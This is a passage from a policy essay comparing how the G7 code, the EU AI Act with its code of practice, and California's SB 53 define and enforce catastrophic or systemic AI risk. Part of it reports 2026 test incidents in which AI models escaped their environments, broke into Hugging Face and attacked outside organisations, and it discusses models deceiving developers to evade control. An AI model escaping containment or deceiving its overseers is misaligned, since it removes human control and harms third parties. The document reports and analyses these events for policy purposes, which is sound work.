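That difference is somewhat reassuring, because the larger developers are more likely to build the most dangerous models. But all these organisations volunteered and described their own practices, so a developer with weak safeguards could stay away or report selectively. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round eventually produced 25 reports, and a second version of the scheme invites a wider range of organisations, including those that only deploy AI or provide it to others. More participants will give a better picture of the industry, but not necessarily of the few companies whose models could contribute to a catastrophe.

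### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" instead of "catastrophic risk", and defines it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model.

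Systemic risk under the EU's AI Act covers more than mass death. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. EU law therefore covers loss of control, which NIST left out of its Generative AI Profile. But the Act doesn't set a number of deaths or amount of damage at which a risk becomes systemic.

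The Act applies its numerical threshold to the model instead, presuming that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The amount of computation is a rough guide to danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

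Article 55 gives providers of these models four additional duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks and theft.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a frontier developer cannot leave public safety out of its objectives, which ISO/IEC 42001 would allow. But the article does not establish how much systemic risk is too much.

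### Risk tiers in the code of practice

For that question, developers turn to the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe it, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then comply with the Act another way.

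A developer that signs has to write acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. It usually does this by defining tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the current model hasn't reached. For biological weapons, a developer might use three tiers: a model that repeats textbook knowledge, a model that speeds up the work of a trained biologist, and a model that gets novices through steps that normally take training. The developer decides in advance which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards. It then tests the model and leaves a safety margin, since testers may have missed something.

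Under the code's fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories decide whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model based on whether its risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must make them acceptable before going ahead, and may have to withhold or withdraw the model in the meantime.

Suppose the company with the laboratory assistant had trained a model large enough for these rules to apply, and had ruled out releasing a third-tier model without a proven filter. Its testers find that the model gets novices past a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The sales team can no longer win the argument by pointing out that novices lack equipment and that an epidemic is unlikely. The tier depends on what the model can do, which the testers have measured, so nobody has to agree on the probability of an attack. The team could still dispute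 the test or say that the filter works, but further testing can help answer those questions.

Signatories still estimate the probability and severity of each risk, and the code accepts a risk matrix as one format for this. However, for the four risks the code singles out (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), a matrix can supplement the tiers but not replace them.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also puts some of the burden of proof on developers. Developers will often need to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A lack of evidence is therefore a reason to test more rigorously, whereas in a risk register it often leads to a low score.

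The weakness is that developers define the tiers themselves. A developer that wanted to release its model could define the third tier as helping novices with every step of an attack, and its model would then fall below that tier. The code requires developers to justify their criteria, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask why a developer chose such a narrow definition.

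### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can evaluate a model itself when the developer's information is insufficient or when the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warns of a systemic risk.

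So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests.

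The first hard case came that summer. During testing, an OpenAI agent escaped its environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model reached the internet and attacked three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office was asking companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

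Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed on the record only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the two incidents because they happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the dispute as being about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

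A broad exemption would leave a serious gap, because a developer can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before putting it on the market. The code of practice covers decisions about development, but the AI Office would have much less to enforce if the Act did not apply at that stage.

People outside the office can also report problems to it. The European Commission has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. If the company with the laboratory assistant had bought its model from a frontier developer, it could use the second channel to report that developer for neglecting biological risks. Such a report could be much stronger than a complaint to a National Contact Point, which cannot order access to the model or fine anyone.

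### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has the most precise definition of any document discussed here. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

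- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Two companies assessing the same danger are now more likely to put it in the same category. But the threshold is low, so the category includes both an accident that seriously injures 51 people and a pandemic that kills a million. The definition separates catastrophes from ordinary harm but does not help a developer rank one catastrophe against another.

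The conditions also exclude some events that most people would call catastrophic. If a human hacker used a model step by step to shut down a country's hospitals, the attack would seem to fall outside the second item because a human was directing it. The law also does not count risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form. A developer could also argue that a pandemic with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year is not a "material" risk, since the law does not define the word. A court might find that a million possible deaths make even a small probability material, but a developer could still use this argument to exclude an unlikely danger from the category before anyone ranks it.

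California's law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates. A new laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and few customers could therefore train a model as dangerous as a higher-revenue developer's and only have to publish a short transparency report and give notice of serious incidents. The definition also covers only models with general-purpose output, so it leaves out the specialised biological design tools that worried NIST.

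Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside assessors and incident response plans. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

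SB 53 is clearer than EU law about models used only inside the company that developed them. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from these models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of this risk to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

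It is much weaker on near misses. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without injuring anyone, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. An escape like those in the summer of 2026 might therefore not qualify. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators deliberately narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. This spares developers paperwork, but near misses are some of the best evidence available about a disaster that has never happened.

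The whistleblower protection is similarly limited. It covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial. A salesperson who learned that a customer wanted help with a pathogen would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### General standards inside a catastrophe framework

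The first item in a large developer's framework under SB 53 is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name any standards, but the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are obvious candidates.

SB 53 reverses the usual order. A company that follows NIST's integration clause starts with a general process and adds catastrophic risk to it, where that risk is weighed against others such as data leaks. Under SB 53, the company starts with a document that covers only catastrophic risk and uses general standards where they help, without letting them determine how important the risk is.

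For example, a developer could use NIST's Govern function to decide which executives are responsible for the framework, and ISO/IEC 42001 to make sure staff keep records, report concerns and correct failures. It could take its test methods from the Berkeley profile. The developer could do all of this without having to score the pandemic against a data leak.

However, the law only requires a developer to describe its approach. A developer that found little of use in the NIST framework could say so and still comply.

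Developers set most of the limits in such frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, far above California's figures. The following month, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons, though it had not established that it could. A decision like this does not fit easily in a general risk register, because it rests on what testers could not rule out rather than on an estimate of likelihood.

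A developer that operates in both California and the EU can use one framework for both. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a template that combines the requirements of SB 53 and the code of practice and marks which passages come from each. It also includes best practices not taken directly from either, because signatories to the code have to keep up with the state of the art. SB 53 and the code are easier to merge with each other than with a guide to all business harm, because both deal with catastrophe and require thresholds, safeguards and a decision on whether to go ahead.

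### Federal pre-emption

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Congress has considered such a law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

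A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, including SB 53, but would put more in their place. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care and the government to be able to block unsafe models. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to block a model.

Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so developers still have to comply with SB 53. But a company that expects Congress to replace the law may have less reason to do more than the minimum.

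### The pauses of 2026

Two frontier developers paused or delayed their own training in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was for better security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it.

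ISO/IEC 42001 would not have required either pause, and the OECD's sentence on halting would have applied only if severe harm had been imminent. NIST's third trigger, the presence of catastrophic risks, comes closer to covering them. The pauses are some evidence that a developer will hold back a profitable model for safety. But the companies also decided when to resume, and a company with less patience or less money might never have paused.

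### Objections to separate rules

One objection is that the thresholds are arbitrary. An earlier version of SB 53 set the line at 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and no new discovery about AI explains why the final law uses 50 deaths or serious injuries. Similarly, a model just below a limit on computing power may be as dangerous as one just above it. Such limits are worse in one respect, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training.

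Most legal limits are arbitrary in this sense. There is little difference between driving at 50 and 51 kilometres an hour, but drivers and police need to agree on what counts as speeding. The better reply is that governments can change the threshold. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department's mandate does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion will stay until legislators revise them.

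Others worry that special rules for catastrophe draw attention away from harm that people are already suffering. Legislators have limited time and developers have limited safety staff, who cannot test a model's knowledge of virology and check whether it discriminates against job applicants at the same time. This is a fair concern about priorities, but a weak argument against separate rules. SB 53 leaves a company's other legal duties in place, and the AI Act has a much longer set of rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Separate rules may even help keep attention on everyday harms, because if a company ranked all risks on one list and gave weight to severity, a few scenarios of mass death could always come first.

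The most serious objection to SB 53 is that developers still choose how much risk to take. The California State Assembly acknowledged that the earlier bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans, and SB 53 likewise lets developers set their own risk thresholds. A developer could comply by publishing a framework that allows it to release almost anything and then following it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, SB 53 also gives developers an incentive to promise less, but under SB 53 they can be fined for breaking their promises.

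Publication helps somewhat. A developer that loosens its framework has to publish the new version within 30 days with a justification, so journalists, investors and rivals can see what it gave up. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A lax framework could therefore embarrass a company, but that would hurt it much less than losing its lead over competitors.

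Fines are unlikely to change this in California, where only the Attorney General can sue and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has promised to withhold a model that fails a certain test, and that waiting would cost it $2 billion, as in the worked example. Releasing the model anyway would save 2,000 times the maximum fine for a single violation. In the EU, the same developer could be fined up to $600 million, which is still less than a third of the cost of waiting. The Commission's power to have the model withdrawn is a stronger deterrent than the fine, because the developer would lose the revenue that made the release attractive.

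### The five tests applied to the three regimes

| Test | G7 code | EU AI Act and code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named category with a threshold | Severe risks listed by type, no threshold | Named category, with a numerical threshold for the model but not for the harm | Yes |
| Can low likelihood cancel extreme severity? | Yes | Less easily, because tiers depend mainly on capability | Possibly, if a court finds the risk not "material" |
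| Stopping rule | A general prohibition with undefined terms | Yes, based on the developer's own criteria | Only what the developer writes into its framework |
| Methods for events that have never happened | Red teaming and independent testing | Capability tests, risk modelling and safety margins | The developer describes its own |
| Outside control of the tolerance | None | The AI Office can question it, test the model and have it withdrawn | The state can enforce it but does not approve it |

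Two of these verdicts are close. The EU's stopping rule comes from a voluntary code, and a developer that has not signed the code could try to satisfy Article 55 without a stopping rule. The EU's rule still passes the test more clearly than NIST's clause, because signatories must define in advance what would make a risk unacceptable, and a regulator can hold them to that definition.

SB 53 is harder to classify because it contains no stopping rule but makes any stopping rule in a developer's own framework legally binding. This makes it harder for a cautious developer to abandon a promise to stop when a competitor releases a similar model. It does almost nothing to restrain a careless developer, which can lawfully write a framework without a stopping rule.
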